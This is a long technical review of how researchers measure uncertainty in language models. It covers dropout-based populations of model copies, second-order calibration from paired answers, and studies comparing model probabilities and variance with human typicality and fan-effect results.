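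The log-odds approximation breaks down when the shifts are large. With s = 3 and p = 0.5, it gives a standard deviation of 0.75, which is above the maximum possible value of 0.5. Large shifts also give improbable tokens a higher average probability across the population than in the intact model. If half the copies raise the log-odds of a token with p = 0.02 by 2 and half lower them by 2, the probabilities become 0.131 and 0.003. The mean more than triples to 0.067, and the normalized uncertainty is 0.96, about half the predicted 1.96. If dropout mostly harms the prediction, the shifts lower the log-odds on average as well as spreading them, so we should use the population's mean probability for p. Finally, s also depends on how the other tokens' logits change, because an alteration that raises every logit by the same amount leaves all the probabilities unchanged.

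### Ignorance and many good answers

Token probability can't always distinguish ignorance from a choice among several true replies. *Experts Don't Cheat* (Johnson, Tarlow et al., 2024) gives the example of a model asked about digit 5641 of π. The model might give "That is 7" a low probability because it hasn't learned the digit, or because it has learned it but spreads its probability over other true replies, such as "Sure, it's an odd number". The probability could be the same in both cases. Entropy doesn't solve the problem, because both ignorance and a wide choice of replies raise it.

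The difficulty begins with the training data. If 1,000 fair coins are tossed once each, about 500 land heads. The same happens with 1,000 coins of which half have two heads and half have two tails. If the coins look identical, a model trained on either set of tosses should predict heads with a probability of 0.5. That is the correct probability for every fair coin, but for each of the other coins the true probability is either 0 or 1.

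The model is calibrated in both cases, since about half the tosses come up heads. Ordinary calibration, which Johnson and colleagues call first-order calibration, allows a model to give different cases the same probability as long as that probability is right on average. A weather forecaster who predicted the yearly average chance of rain every day would be calibrated, but the forecasts would be little help in judging whether a particular day will be wet.

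A passage in the training data usually has only one continuation, so the data don't directly show whether another writer would have continued it differently. Models learn how continuations vary by comparing similar passages, but this requires assumptions about which passages count as similar. Johnson and colleagues cite a 2020 proof that, without assumptions about the source of the answers, it is in general impossible to determine from single answers how close a model is to the true probabilities.

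### Predicting pairs of answers

A second toss tells the two collections of coins apart. Two tosses of a fair coin match half the time, while two tosses of a coin with identical sides always match. Johnson and colleagues built a training method on this idea. It works as follows:

1. Collect two independent answers to each question, for example from two people who label the same image.
2. Train a model to predict the first answer from the question, and the second answer from the question and the first answer together.
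3. For any answer y, compute the probability the model gives it as a first answer. Call this a.
4. Tell the model that the first answer was y, and compute the probability that the second answer will also be y. Call this b.
5. Calculate the variance as a(b − a).

Johnson and colleagues compare the model to a student who looks at someone else's answer, which doesn't help a student who already knows the subject. If the model already has the right probabilities, one person's answer doesn't improve its prediction of another's, so b equals a and the variance is 0. If the model lacks information, the first answer supplies some, and b rises above a.

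The formula works because the two answers to a question are independent. Suppose the model can't distinguish between several questions, and the true probability of y is q, which varies from one question to another. For any one question, both answers are y with probability q². A calibrated model therefore gives y a probability equal to the average of q, which is a, and gives the pair (y, y) a probability equal to the average of q², which is ab. Subtracting a² from ab leaves the average of q² minus the square of the average of q, which is the variance of q.

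For the fair coins, a and b are both 0.5 and the variance is 0. For the coins with identical sides, b is 1 and the variance is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. If half the coins land heads 90% of the time and half land heads 10% of the time, the average probability that two tosses of the same coin both land heads is 0.41, so b is 0.41 ÷ 0.5 = 0.82 and the variance is 0.16.

The pair method uses the probabilities of a single network to estimate the variance that a population of copies is supposed to estimate. The two measures differ slightly, because population variance is the spread of the copies' predictions, whereas the pair method estimates the spread of the true probabilities among questions that the model treats alike.

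Johnson and colleagues showed the difference in an experiment on images, each labelled by more than 50 people. They trained models to predict the share of people who would choose each of ten labels. An ensemble of eight networks had an average predicted variance of 0.014, summed over the labels, but an average squared error of 0.053. In a harder version, with extra labels and scrambled pixels in the middle of the images, the ensemble's error rose to 0.148 while its predicted variance stayed at 0.014. The eight networks predicted similar shares, but those shares were wrong. The better of two pair-trained models predicted variances of 0.054 and 0.153 in the two versions, close to its actual errors of 0.052 and 0.150. This model and the ensemble were both 94.9% accurate on the ordinary version.

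Johnson and colleagues also trained a small transformer, with 19 million parameters, on pairs of true statements about digits of π. Here they measured confidence as the ratio a ÷ b, which equals 1 when seeing an answer doesn't help, however many ways there are to phrase the reply. For digit 2506, which the model hadn't learned, a statement that the digit is spelled S-E-V-E-N had a confidence of 0.09, and "That's an even number" had 0.53. These are close to the 0.1 and 0.5 expected from complete ignorance, since one digit in ten is a seven and half of them are even. "That's the number six" had a confidence of 0.29, higher than the expected 0.1.

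The method needs paired answers. Johnson and colleagues suggest collecting them for fine-tuning, the extra training that adapts a finished model to a task. An existing model such as GPT-2 would therefore still need further training before it could output its variance.

### What second-order calibration guarantees

Second-order calibration requires a model's predicted mean and variance to both be correct on average. For example, across all the questions for which a model predicts a mean of 0.5 and a variance of 0.16, the true probabilities should have that mean and variance. Johnson and colleagues proved that a model is calibrated in this sense exactly when it is calibrated in the ordinary sense at predicting pairs of answers to the same question.

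The guarantee is that, for any chosen failure rate f, the true probability lies within √(variance ÷ f) of the prediction in at least a fraction 1 − f of cases. If a model predicts heads at 0.5 with a variance of 0.0004, then at least 95% of such coins (f = 0.05) have a true probability within 0.09 of 0.5. With a variance of 0.16 and the same f, the range is wider than the whole probability scale, so it excludes no values. The guarantee applies to groups of cases and doesn't show which coins fall outside the range.

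If a calibrated model answers only when the confidence ratio, a ÷ b, is at least 0.95, at most 5% of its answers will be ones the true source would never give. In the π experiment, the share of false statements was usually a little below this limit. But the ratio sometimes exceeded 1, which is impossible for a calibrated model, and it occasionally reached about 10,000 when the first answer was garbled.

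*Can we trust our models?* (2026) defines a weaker condition, which it calls epistemic calibration. Suppose a model predicts a 0.6 probability of yes for two equal-sized groups of questions, with low variance for one group and high variance for the other. If the true share of yes answers is 0.7 in one group and 0.5 in the other, the model passes an ordinary calibration test because the overall share is 0.6, but it fails the epistemic test, which checks each combination of mean and variance separately. Because the epistemic test checks only whether the mean is right in each group, a model could pass it with variances that are all too small.

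Collecting more than two answers per question allows stronger guarantees. *Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* (2024) shows how to make a model's aleatoric estimate match the true average over the cases that receive the same prediction. But the data required grows with *m*^*k*, where *m* is the number of possible answers and *k* is the number collected per question. For pairs of tokens from GPT-2's vocabulary, *m*^*k* is 50,257², or about 2.5 billion.

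*The Minimax Rate of Perturbed Second-Order Calibration* (Ciosek, Rafiee and colleagues, 2026) examines how well we can check second-order calibration from pairs of yes-or-no answers. It shows that without further assumptions, no method is guaranteed to estimate the true calibration error closely, however many pairs it uses. When predictions can take any value, almost no two questions receive exactly the same mean and variance, so there may be no group to average over. The proof uses questions whose answers never vary. The second answer then always repeats the first and adds no information, so the problem reduces to checking ordinary calibration. Earlier work had shown that this is impossible if we assume only that the true frequencies change continuously with the prediction.

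Their solution is to add a small amount of random noise to the reported mean and variance, so that neighbouring predictions mix. This makes it possible to estimate the calibration error of the noisy predictions. Apart from a logarithmic factor, the estimate's error shrinks with the square root of the number of pairs, so halving it takes about four times as many pairs. Ciosek and colleagues proved that no method can beat this square-root rate in the worst case. The guarantee applies only to predictions with the noise added. Sorting predictions into fixed bins also makes calibration error possible to estimate, but the guarantee then covers only averages within each bin.

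Pairs of answers can be used to correct a poor variance estimate as well as to detect one. In a test on artificial data, Ciosek and colleagues trained 20 networks on the same 24 examples, so the networks' disagreement was a poor measure of what they had failed to learn, and its correlation with the true variance was 0.10. After a correction based on 20,000 pairs of answers, the correlation rose to 0.74 and the calibration error fell from 0.37 to 0.04. In another simulation, about referring patients to specialists, the raw variance correctly identified the patients who would benefit most from a referral, but it was about 0.06 when the true figure was about 0.14. A rule that weighed the expected benefit against the cost of a referral could therefore reject the entire group, even though the ranking was correct.

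### Does the choice of population decide the answer?

A critic could object that "the variance of the model" doesn't exist, because the variance depends on which copies we choose to make. The mathematics supports much of this objection. If the alterations are small and independent, the variance of a token's probability is approximately

variance of p ≈ sum over weights of (sensitivity of p to the weight)² × (variance of the weight across copies)

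The model and the prompt determine how sensitive a token's probability is to each weight, but the researcher chooses how much each weight varies. Suppose a network has two weights. After "A robin is a", the probability of "bird" has a sensitivity of 0.3 to the first weight and 0.1 to the second. After "A penguin is a", the sensitivities are 0.1 and 0.3. In a population of networks where only the first weight varies, with a standard deviation of 0.1, the probability of "bird" has a standard deviation of 0.03 after the robin prompt and 0.01 after the penguin prompt. Varying only the second weight, with the same standard deviation, reverses these figures. Both results are correct for the same network, so which prediction counts as more uncertain depends on which weight the researcher varies.

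Bayesian statistics offers a principled way to vary the weights, according to how plausible their values are given the training data. Gal and Ghahramani argued that dropout approximates this. The exact calculation is infeasible for large language models, and outsiders usually don't have the training data. Grünefeld and colleagues tested what happens when researchers substitute other text. They trained a small language model to classify posts from 20 online newsgroups, then used posts on one subject at a time to estimate how much its weights should vary. The estimate from computing posts made the model look unusually certain about computing. With that estimate, uncertainty relative to the estimate from all the posts was 0.28 for computing posts and 1.88 for posts from general discussion groups, on a scale where the average is 1.

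The estimates differed less in their rankings than in their magnitudes. The single-subject estimates ranked individual posts much as the full estimate did, with correlations between 0.92 and 0.96. Letting every weight vary equally, which ignores the data, gave a correlation of 0.98. On small artificial classification problems, where Grünefeld and colleagues could calculate the Bayesian variance almost exactly, the correlation between its rankings and those from equal variation ranged from 0.44 to 0.99. These results suggest that the two-weight example is an extreme case and that reasonable populations often give high variance to the same inputs.

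When Toure and Stephens repeated the retina experiment with a dropout population, the ranking of their methods changed. Dividing variance by the mean had been the best of ten methods, scoring 0.285 against 0.436 for mutual information (lower is better). With dropout, it scored 0.419 and mutual information scored 0.425, while a third method, based on which grades the copies traded off against each other, did far better than both. They also found that separating aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty depends on whether the whole network varies. They mislabelled some training images at random, which should raise aleatoric uncertainty and leave epistemic uncertainty unchanged. The two estimates stayed separate when every layer varied during training, but when only a final layer varied on top of a fixed pretrained network, the epistemic estimate rose by at least 0.74% for every 1% rise in the aleatoric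 one.

The size of the variance is its least meaningful feature because it depends on how strongly we alter the network. Doubling s, the strength of the alteration, roughly doubles every standard deviation, so a figure such as 0.05 means little without the dropout rate. Even at the same rate, variances from different models aren't comparable, because dropout may disturb one network much more than another. Grünefeld and colleagues found a similar problem with a measure that assumes equal variation in every weight. They used the uncertainty scores of three language models to learn which answers were likely to be wrong, but the resulting method did no better than chance on a fourth model. In some cases, high uncertainty in the fourth model was associated with correct answers.

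Dropout may not be a natural choice for newer models. Grünefeld and colleagues ruled it out for the Llama, OLMo and Phi models they tested because developers had trained these without dropout. Such a network has never had to work with missing units, so the spread across its dropout copies may mostly reflect the damage from removing them. *TokUR* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) instead adds random noise to the weights that control attention, the mechanism by which a transformer draws on earlier tokens. Someone must still choose how strong the noise is and which weights receive it.

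The sensitivity of a probability to any weight is p(1 − p) times the sensitivity of its log-odds, so the factor p(1 − p) remains whichever small alterations are made. The choice of population changes only s. If GPT-2's dropout variance fails to match human uncertainty, the cause could therefore be the level of the token probabilities, the way dropout disturbs the network, or a real difference between GPT-2 and people. Comparing spreads in log-odds would remove most of probability's influence. Repeating the test on separately trained models, such as the ten runs of each PolyPythias model, would show whether the result depends on dropout.

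## Typicality experiments with populations of models

The evidence that variance behaves differently in encoder-only and decoder-only models comes from a 2023 study by Roberts and colleagues, published in the AAAI conference proceedings in 2024. They repeated an earlier typicality experiment using populations of models instead of single models. In both types of model, the category word was more probable after typical items. But its probability varied more across copies after atypical items in encoder-only models and after typical items in decoder-only models.

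### The single-model study

Misra and colleagues tested whether typicality affects language models' probabilities as it affects human response times. They took 565 items in ten categories from Rosch's 1975 study, in which 209 native English speakers had rated how good an example of its category each item was. They turned each item into a sentence such as "A robin is a bird" and recorded the log probability each model assigned to the category word. The models included GPT, GPT-2, BERT and RoBERTa.

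The Spearman correlation between log-probability and typicality, which compares only the order of the items, ranged from 0.24 to 0.41. Every model gave higher average probabilities to the more typical half of the items, but the gap between the halves was smaller than in people's ratings. Log-probabilities from larger models generally correlated more strongly with the ratings.

Misra and colleagues also tested a 5-gram model, a much simpler model that predicts each word from the previous four using counts of word sequences in Wikipedia. It had the weakest correlation with human typicality, but several of the smaller transformers, including DistilGPT-2, did little better. Much of the match could therefore come from short phrases that are common in text.

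A second experiment used made-up properties. People are more willing to extend a new fact to all birds if they learn it about robins than if they learn it about penguins. Misra and colleagues gave the models sentences such as "Robins can dax" and measured the probability of "All birds can dax". A model might repeat "can dax" whatever the category, so they adjusted for the probability of the same claim about an unrelated category. They made a similar adjustment using premises with shuffled words. The remaining correlations with typicality ranged from 0.27 to 0.45. Decoder-only models did better than encoder-only models of similar size in this experiment, so which type looks more human depends partly on the task. Larger models had almost no advantage.

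### Nine models, 50 copies each

Roberts and colleagues used the first of these experiments. They tested three models from the BERT family, two from the RoBERTa family, the original GPT and three from the GPT-2 family, ranging from 66 million to 355 million parameters. They made 50 copies of each model at a dropout rate of 0.1 and measured the probability each copy assigned to the category word.

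Most of the correlations are within a single category. When the category is bird, only the item in the prompt changes, so a difference in probability must come from the item. Comparing a robin with a chair would also change the category word from "bird" to "furniture".

Probability correlated significantly with typicality in 86 of the 90 combinations of model and category. The exceptions were tool in DistilBERT, DistilGPT-2 and RoBERTa Base, and vegetable in DistilBERT. Across all ten categories together, the correlation was much higher in encoder-only models than in decoder-only ones.

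The correlations across all categories were lower in the populations than in the intact models, and Roberts and colleagues concluded that single models overestimate the effect. But part of this drop is a predictable result of their method, which treated each copy's answer as a separate data point instead of averaging the answers. Random variation between copies weakens a correlation even if the average answers are unchanged. For example, if an intact model's probabilities correlate with typicality at 0.40, and dropout adds random variation equal to a quarter of the variance between items, the correlation falls to 0.40 ÷ √1.25, or about 0.36. Averaging the 50 copies before calculating the correlation would remove most of this reduction.

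Treating every answer as a separate data point also makes the results look more certain than they are. Fifty copies give 2,800 answers for a category of 56 items. If those answers were independent, a correlation of 0.04 would be significant at the 0.05 level. With 56 data points, the correlation would have to be about 0.26. The copies share most of their network, so 56 is a better guide to the sample size than 2,800. Roberts and colleagues present the narrow confidence bounds of their populations as a benefit of the method, but adding copies can't make up for a small number of items.

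Roberts and colleagues' second experiment tested structural priming, the tendency to favour a sentence structure that one has just encountered. Sinclair and colleagues had reported the effect in language models in 2022. In the populations, the GPT-2 and RoBERTa models gave a sentence a higher probability after another sentence with the same structure. But a preceding sentence with the same meaning and a different structure raised the probability 93% to 98% as much. Roberts and colleagues therefore found no structural priming in GPT-2 and only marginal signs of it in RoBERTa. They had also changed the experimental set-up, which might have given the same result with a single model, so the experiment doesn't show that results from single models are misleading.

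### The link with training frequency

Models might assign higher probabilities to common words whether or not they name typical items. To check this, Roberts and colleagues used word counts from BERT's training text. An item's frequency didn't correlate with its typicality or with the copies' agreement about it, and correlated only slightly (−0.08) with BERT's probabilities.

The average frequency of a category's items mattered much more. BERT's probabilities tracked typicality best in categories whose items were common in its training text. Across the ten categories, the correlation between average frequency and the strength of the typicality effect was 0.7. Without the tool and toy categories, which didn't fit the trend, it was 0.98.

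The higher figure is hard to interpret because Roberts and colleagues dropped the two categories after seeing that they were outliers. They suggest that people prefer to name things at a particular level of detail, and that "tool" and "toy" are too general for many of the items. People usually call a hammer "a hammer" rather than "a tool". But the same explanation should apply to furniture, since people usually call a chair "a chair", and furniture fitted the trend. Even the correlation of 0.7 is imprecise, since with ten categories its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.13 to 0.92.

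Two other results link the typicality effect to how often a category appears in the training text. When Roberts and colleagues kept only the categories whose items appeared more than 60,000 times on average in BERT's training text, the overall correlation between probability and typicality rose in every model. Typicality then accounted for 10% to 25% of the variance in probability (correlations of about 0.32 to 0.50) in every population except the original GPT's. The typicality effect in well-represented categories also tended to survive higher dropout rates. A weak effect in one category may therefore mean that the model has seen too little text about that category.

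### Disagreement among the copies

Roberts and colleagues expected the copies' probabilities to vary more as items became less typical. They measured this variation by normalized population uncertainty, the standard deviation of the probabilities divided by their mean. In encoder-only models, it rose as typicality fell, as predicted. The trend tended to be strongest in the categories where probability tracked typicality best.

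In decoder-only models, normalized uncertainty fell as typicality fell, so the copies agreed more about unusual members of a category than about typical ones. This reversal didn't seem to be strongest in the categories where probability tracked typicality best. Roberts and colleagues inferred that population uncertainty represents something entirely different in the two types of model.

In their 2024 paper on the fan effect, Roberts and colleagues word the result differently, writing that standard deviations tended to "positively correlate with typicality in encoder-only models". "Typicality" here probably refers to the typicality ranks used in the original analysis, which a figure caption describes as inversely related to typicality. A positive correlation with rank means that the copies of BERT disagreed more about less typical items. Taken literally, the 2024 sentence would mean that they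 disagreed more about robins than about penguins. The conclusion of the 2023 paper also lists the "surprising increase in CLM [causal language model] certainty with decreased typicality" as a subject for future work.

The 2024 sentence also omits the division by the mean, which could change the encoder result. The raw standard deviation shrank along with the mean probability, and less typical items had lower probabilities, so it could easily have fallen as typicality fell in encoder-only models too. Moore and colleagues used the raw standard deviation across 30 copies in later experiments with larger models, so their variance results can't be compared directly with these.

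### How much comes from probability alone

The log-odds approximation from the previous section can separate the effect of probability from the effect of dropout. Normalized uncertainty is approximately (1 − p)s, where s is the spread in log-odds that dropout causes. If s is the same for every item, normalized uncertainty rises as probability falls.

The encoder result may therefore owe something to probability alone. The decoder result can't, because probability also rose with typicality in decoder-only models, and equal noise would have made normalized uncertainty fall. Suppose a model gives "bird" a probability of 0.20 after a typical bird and 0.05 after an atypical one. For normalized uncertainty to be higher for the typical bird, its s must be more than 0.95 ÷ 0.80 = 1.19 times as large as the atypical bird's, a difference of about 19%. The difference needed depends heavily on the level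 of the probabilities:

| Probability after typical item | Probability after atypical item | Extra log-odds noise the typical item needs for a reversal |
|---|---|---|
| 0.67 | 0.40 | 82% |
| 0.20 | 0.05 | 19% |
| 0.02 | 0.005 | 1.5% |

If GPT-2 gives category words probabilities of only a few per cent, 1 − p barely changes between items, and normalized uncertainty is almost the same as s. The trend would then reverse if dropout disturbed typical items even slightly more than atypical ones. If BERT's probabilities are also this low, probability alone would explain little of the encoder result, and s would probably have to be larger for atypical items.

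With 50 copies, a standard deviation typically has a sampling error of about 10%, so small differences in s between any two birds are hard to detect. The case for a reversal therefore depends on the trend across the 50 to 60 items in each category.

If dropout disturbs typical items more in GPT-2, competition from other words might be the reason. After "A robin is a", a decoder-only model can continue with "small", "symbol" or many other words. An encoder-only model filling the gap in "A robin is a ___." can use the full stop, which makes an adjective such as "small" unlikely. Misra and colleagues' example sentence ends with a full stop, so the two types of model may have had slightly different tasks. If people write about robins in more varied ways than about rare birds, GPT-2 might have more plausible continuations for the robin, and dropout would have more ways to change the odds of "bird".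 The existing probabilities are enough to test this conjecture by measuring s for each item and checking whether it rises with typicality.

### People rarely state the obvious

Roberts and colleagues offer a different explanation. People don't usually say extremely obvious things such as "A sparrow is a bird", so a model trained on conversational text might have had few examples of that sentence to learn from, and its copies might differ in how they complete it. Roberts and colleagues couldn't readily test this because GPT-2's training data was unavailable.

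The explanation also has to account for the probabilities, which rose with typicality in GPT-2 too. If its training data rarely stated that sparrows are birds, we might expect GPT-2 to give "bird" a low probability after "A sparrow is a". The missing sentences would therefore have to make the copies disagree without making "bird" less probable for sparrows than for unusual birds. That could happen if GPT-2 inferred the category from other facts about sparrows, and dropout disrupted this inference more easily than a memorised phrase. The missing sentences could also have lowered the probabilities of typical items somewhat, which would fit the weaker link between probability and typicality in decoder-only models.

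RoBERTa provides some evidence against the explanation. Its training data included OpenWebText, a public recreation of GPT-2's training data, but its copies still disagreed more about atypical items than typical ones. The evidence is limited because RoBERTa was also trained on Wikipedia, where an article about a sparrow is likely to state that it is a bird.

Researchers could test the explanation more directly by counting how often OpenWebText states the categories of typical and atypical items. They could also repeat the experiment on a decoder-only model with public training data, such as OLMo. If the explanation is right, the copies should disagree most about items whose category the training text rarely states, whether typical or not.

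### Architecture or training

BERT and GPT-2 differ in reading direction, training task and training text, and any of these could have caused the reversal. The original GPT could have helped to separate these causes, because it is a decoder-only model like GPT-2 but was trained on BookCorpus, a collection of books that was also part of BERT's training text. If GPT's copies behaved like GPT-2's, the web pages in GPT-2's training data would be a less likely cause. If they behaved like BERT's, the training data would be a more likely cause than the architecture.

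One table in the 2023 paper wrongly lists GPT as a masked model. The text reports one direction for masked models and the opposite direction for all causal models, so the direction reported for GPT depends on how Roberts and colleagues classified it. If they classified it as masked, the evidence about decoder-only models comes from three models in the GPT-2 family, one of which is a compressed version of another.

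The significance threshold was also lenient. The figure for normalized uncertainty uses p < 0.08 for the correlations within categories. If typicality had no relationship with uncertainty, about seven of the 90 combinations would pass this threshold by chance. Chance is unlikely to explain a consistent difference between the two types of model, but the nine models don't provide independent tests, because models from the same family share much of their training data and all nine were tested on the same items.

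A dropout rate of 0.1 can disturb different networks to a similar degree in one task and to very different degrees in another. Roberts and colleagues compared the distribution of each population's probabilities with that of the intact model, using a statistic that is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap. In the typicality experiment, the statistic was 0.05 to 0.07 for BERT models and 0.03 to 0.08 for GPT-2 models. In the priming experiment, it was 0.03 to 0.05 for BERT models and 0.29 to 0.51 for GPT-2 models.

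The location of the dropout may also matter. *Dropout Robustness and Cognitive Profiling of Transformer Models via Stochastic Inference* (2026) points out that most earlier studies of Monte Carlo dropout tested only a few model families and didn't isolate the effect of its location in the network. Its experiments cover 19 models and vary the location, for example between the attention layers and the feed-forward layers, which process each token separately.

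*Seq vs Seq* (2025) would allow a better comparison because it introduces pairs of encoder-only and decoder-only models, in several sizes, with the same training data, underlying architecture and training recipe. The models in a pair still differ in training task and in which surrounding words they can use. But if the reversal appeared in these pairs, differences in training text couldn't explain it. If it disappeared, the original result would probably reflect something particular to GPT-2 or its training data.

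### Later comparisons of encoders and decoders

Later typicality studies have compared many more models, but they measure similarity, sentence probability or ratings rather than disagreement among copies of a model. They can therefore test whether encoder-only models capture typicality better, but not whether variance changes in opposite directions.

The largest comparison favours encoders. *From Tokens to Thoughts* (Shani, Soffer and colleagues, 2025) tested more than 40 models with up to 72 billion parameters on 1,049 items from the classic studies by Rosch and by McCloskey and Glucksberg. It measured the similarity between the embeddings (the lists of numbers that represent words inside a model) of an item and its category, such as "robin" and "bird". At the input layer, before the model has processed any context, BERT's similarities correlated at 0.38 with human typicality. Most decoder-only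 models were below 0.15, though many were far larger than BERT.

GloVe and Word2Vec, two older methods that produce one fixed embedding per word, also did better than most decoder-only models. Neither is a transformer, so reading text in both directions can't be the whole reason for BERT's advantage. Shani and colleagues suggest that the difference comes from the training objective, since some models were trained to represent words well and others to predict the next token. The correlations were generally even weaker at the later layers that best separated the categories than in the input embeddings, although input embeddings leave out most of what a decoder-only model computes.

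Vemuri, Shah and Varma (2024), in *How Well Do Deep Learning Models Capture Human Concepts?*, found a less consistent pattern across 27 categories. They defined typicality as the share of people who named an item when listing members of its category, and compared each item's embedding with the category average. MiniLM, a small transformer, had the highest average correlation at 0.43, followed by GloVe at 0.42. An OpenAI embedding model that they classed as GPT scored 0.30, and RoBERTa-large scored 0.27.

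Sentence probabilities are also still used. *How Humans and LLMs Organize Conceptual Knowledge* (2025) tested Italian categories such as types of drinking glass. It compared the probabilities of two sentences of the form "X is a type of Y", one about the item people named most often and one about the item they named least often. The models identified the more typical item more accurately when people had named it much more often than the other, and less accurately in categories where people had named many items.

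These indirect measures may also understate a model's knowledge of typicality. Gupta, Haarer and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-Language Typicality Effects in a Multilingual Large Language Model*, explained typicality to GPT-4o-mini and asked it to rate items from 1 to 10. Its average ratings over ten attempts had a correlation of 0.69 with English norms across eight categories, well above the highest correlation in Misra and colleagues' sentence test, 0.41. The correlation was 0.74 in French but only 0.17 in Portuguese, for which the human data came from children. GPT-4o-mini is much newer than GPT-2, and the items and human data were different, so the improvement can't be credited solely to asking for ratings directly. But the result makes it harder to argue that GPT-type models lack human-like knowledge of typicality just because the probability of "bird" tracks it weakly.

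## Memory experiments on the fan effect

The typicality experiments tested how strongly a model associates "robin" with "bird". Roberts and colleagues (2024) instead tested whether a model could determine if "robin" was on a list of birds in its prompt. Typical items should make the model less certain in this task, the reverse of the prediction for the typicality experiments, because a typical bird is easy to confuse with others on the list.

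### Was the robin on the list?

The experiment used Rosch's ten categories: birds, clothing, fruit, furniture, sports, tools, toys, vegetables, vehicles and weapons. Each has about 60 items. Roberts and colleagues randomly selected half the items in a category and wrote a prompt with four parts:

1. Instructions to answer "present" if an item is on the list and "absent" if it isn't.
2. The selected items, separated by commas.
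3. Two worked examples, one with an item on the list and one with a missing item.
4. An unfinished sentence, such as "According to the list, robin is".

They then recorded the probabilities of "present" and "absent" as the next word. They made 50 dropout copies of each model and used the median of the copies' probabilities as the combined result. They did this ten times for each model and category, with new copies and a new list each time.

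A fan effect would make "absent" less probable for typical missing items than for unusual ones. Of the six models tested, only Mistral and SOLAR clearly showed this, across a range of categories. Llama-3 showed a slight trend in the same direction, and RoBERTa, GPT-2 and Llama-2 showed no significant correlation. "Significant" here means a correlation stronger than 0.3, a rule of thumb from a statistics textbook, rather than a low p-value.

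SOLAR's developers built it from Mistral, so the two models are not independent cases. The negative results for RoBERTa and GPT-2 are also hard to interpret. Both are much smaller than the other four models and may have been unable to follow the instructions, in which case the experiment couldn't have detected a fan effect in them.

### Items that were on the list

The effect didn't hold for items on the list. In Mistral, "present" became more probable as typicality increased, which is the opposite of a fan effect. In SOLAR, the direction varied by category.

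Roberts and colleagues explain this by comparing the task to looking for a card in a deck. Someone who finds the card knows it is there, but someone who doesn't may have overlooked it, which is easier with a common card than with an unusual one. On this account, finding an item on the list removes the uncertainty that the fan effect depends on.

This is plausible for a model, which can draw on the whole list while it answers. But people in fan experiments have to rely on memory, and a higher fan slows them down even when they correctly recognise a fact they studied. The models therefore reproduced only half of the human effect. Roberts and colleagues know of no experiment that let people check the list, and they call for one.

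A simpler explanation for Mistral's results could be that typical items bias the model towards "present", whether or not they are on the list. This would make "absent" less probable for typical missing items and "present" more probable for typical listed items, as happened in Mistral. The fan effect would then be a result of this bias, and the token probabilities would reflect how familiar an item seems. SOLAR's inconsistent results for listed items fit this explanation less well.

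### People and places

Roberts and colleagues also recreated Anderson's original experiment with Mistral and SOLAR, running three trials per model. Each prompt contained 26 facts, such as "The Nurse is in the Studio", and asked whether a particular person was in a particular place. Nine people appeared in one fact each, four in two and three in three, and the places followed the same pattern. The researchers paired people with places at random to control for natural associations, such as a priest in a church. As before, the group's answer was the median of 50 copies.

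When the fact was missing from the list, both models gave "absent" a lower probability if the person had a higher fan. A higher fan for the place also lowered this probability in Mistral, though less strongly, but raised it in SOLAR. All these correlations had p-values of 0.01 or less. When the fact was on the list, none of the correlations was significant.

Roberts and colleagues interpret the stronger effect of the person's fan as matching human results, because Radvansky and Zacks had found a fan effect for objects but not for places. But that study tested memory for objects in places. When Radvansky and colleagues tested people in places in 1993, the two fans had similar effects for large places such as hotels, and the place's fan had the larger effect for small places such as telephone booths.

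Anderson's design gives a more direct comparison. *ACT-R Tutorial* (2005) lists human response times for each combination of fans, which average out as follows:

| Fan | Studied facts, by person's fan | Studied facts, by place's fan | New pairings, by person's fan | New pairings, by place's fan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.14 s | 1.17 s | 1.24 s | 1.23 s |
| 2 | 1.20 s | 1.20 s | 1.35 s | 1.30 s |
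| 3 | 1.27 s | 1.25 s | 1.34 s | 1.40 s |

In the human experiments, new pairings correspond to the missing facts. Raising the place's fan from 1 to 3 slowed participants' responses to these pairings by 0.17 seconds, and raising the person's fan slowed them by 0.10 seconds. The models therefore differ from people in which fan has the larger effect, and nothing in the human data resembles SOLAR's increase in certainty when more people share a place.

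The experiment also included people and places with a fan of 0, because Roberts and colleagues drew from 20 people and 20 places but used only 16 of each in the 26 facts. Rejecting a pilot who appears nowhere in the list is easy because there are no competing facts to sort out. The correlation between fan and the probability of "absent" would therefore be negative even if that probability were the same for fans of 1, 2 and 3, as long as it were higher for unmentioned people. Separate results for fans of 1 to 3 would show how much of the correlation comes from competition between facts.

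### Larger fans in GPT-4.1

Cao, Schooler and Zafarani (2025), in *Analyzing Memory Effects in Large Language Models*, tested fans of up to 20 in OpenAI's GPT-4.1. They paired invented object names with invented place names, so the model couldn't rely on associations from its training. The false pairs recombined names from the studied pairs, which rules out the problem of unmentioned people. Each of the five runs had 980 studied pairs and 980 false ones.

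As fan rose from 1 to 20, the share of false pairs the model accepted increased from 16.9% to 52.5%. The share of studied pairs it accepted stayed close to 100%, at 97.0% for a fan of 1 and 98.8% for 20. As in Roberts and colleagues' experiments, the fan effect appeared only for pairs that weren't on the list.

Cao and colleagues also calculated the log-odds of "old" (studied) against "new". As fan increased, the average rose from −4.7 to about 0 for false pairs and from 6.6 to 8.3 for studied pairs. A higher fan pushed the model towards "old" in both cases, just as typicality seemed to push Mistral towards "present". Cao and colleagues point out that ACT-R predicts weaker evidence for studied pairs as fan increases. Their results fit better with theories in which a pair seems more familiar the more often its parts appeared among the studied facts.

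Some human results look similar. In a 1983 experiment by Reder and Ross, people accepted 9% of false facts at a fan of 1 and 22% at a fan of 4, but their recognition of studied facts did not consistently decline. A bias towards familiar combinations may therefore be human-like, even if it isn't the mechanism in ACT-R.

GPT-4.1's log-odds for false pairs also became more scattered as fan increased, with the range containing the middle half widening from 6.1 to 8.8. This is variation between different pairs in a single model. It doesn't show how much copies of the model would disagree about the same pair, which outsiders can't measure for GPT-4.1.

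### The result for variance

Roberts and colleagues report the variance result in a single sentence. They repeated the correlation analysis for the category lists with population variance in place of token probability, and "found no significant correlations". They give no coefficients or plots for this analysis and don't say whether they divided the spread by the mean, as they had in 2023. They report no variance result for the people and places. The first version of the paper, from July 2024, contained no variance analysis.

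They conclude that the result reinforces the possibility that variance in decoder-only models doesn't capture human-like uncertainty. They add that researchers need to develop a measure of model uncertainty consistent with human uncertainty. They use "may" both when they make the claim about variance and when they discuss it later, so they present it as a possibility that needs more work.

The 2024 result doesn't straightforwardly repeat the 2023 one. The July version describes the earlier correlation as "reversed in causal language models", which the published version omits. Even if the correlation is reversed, variance carries information about typicality.

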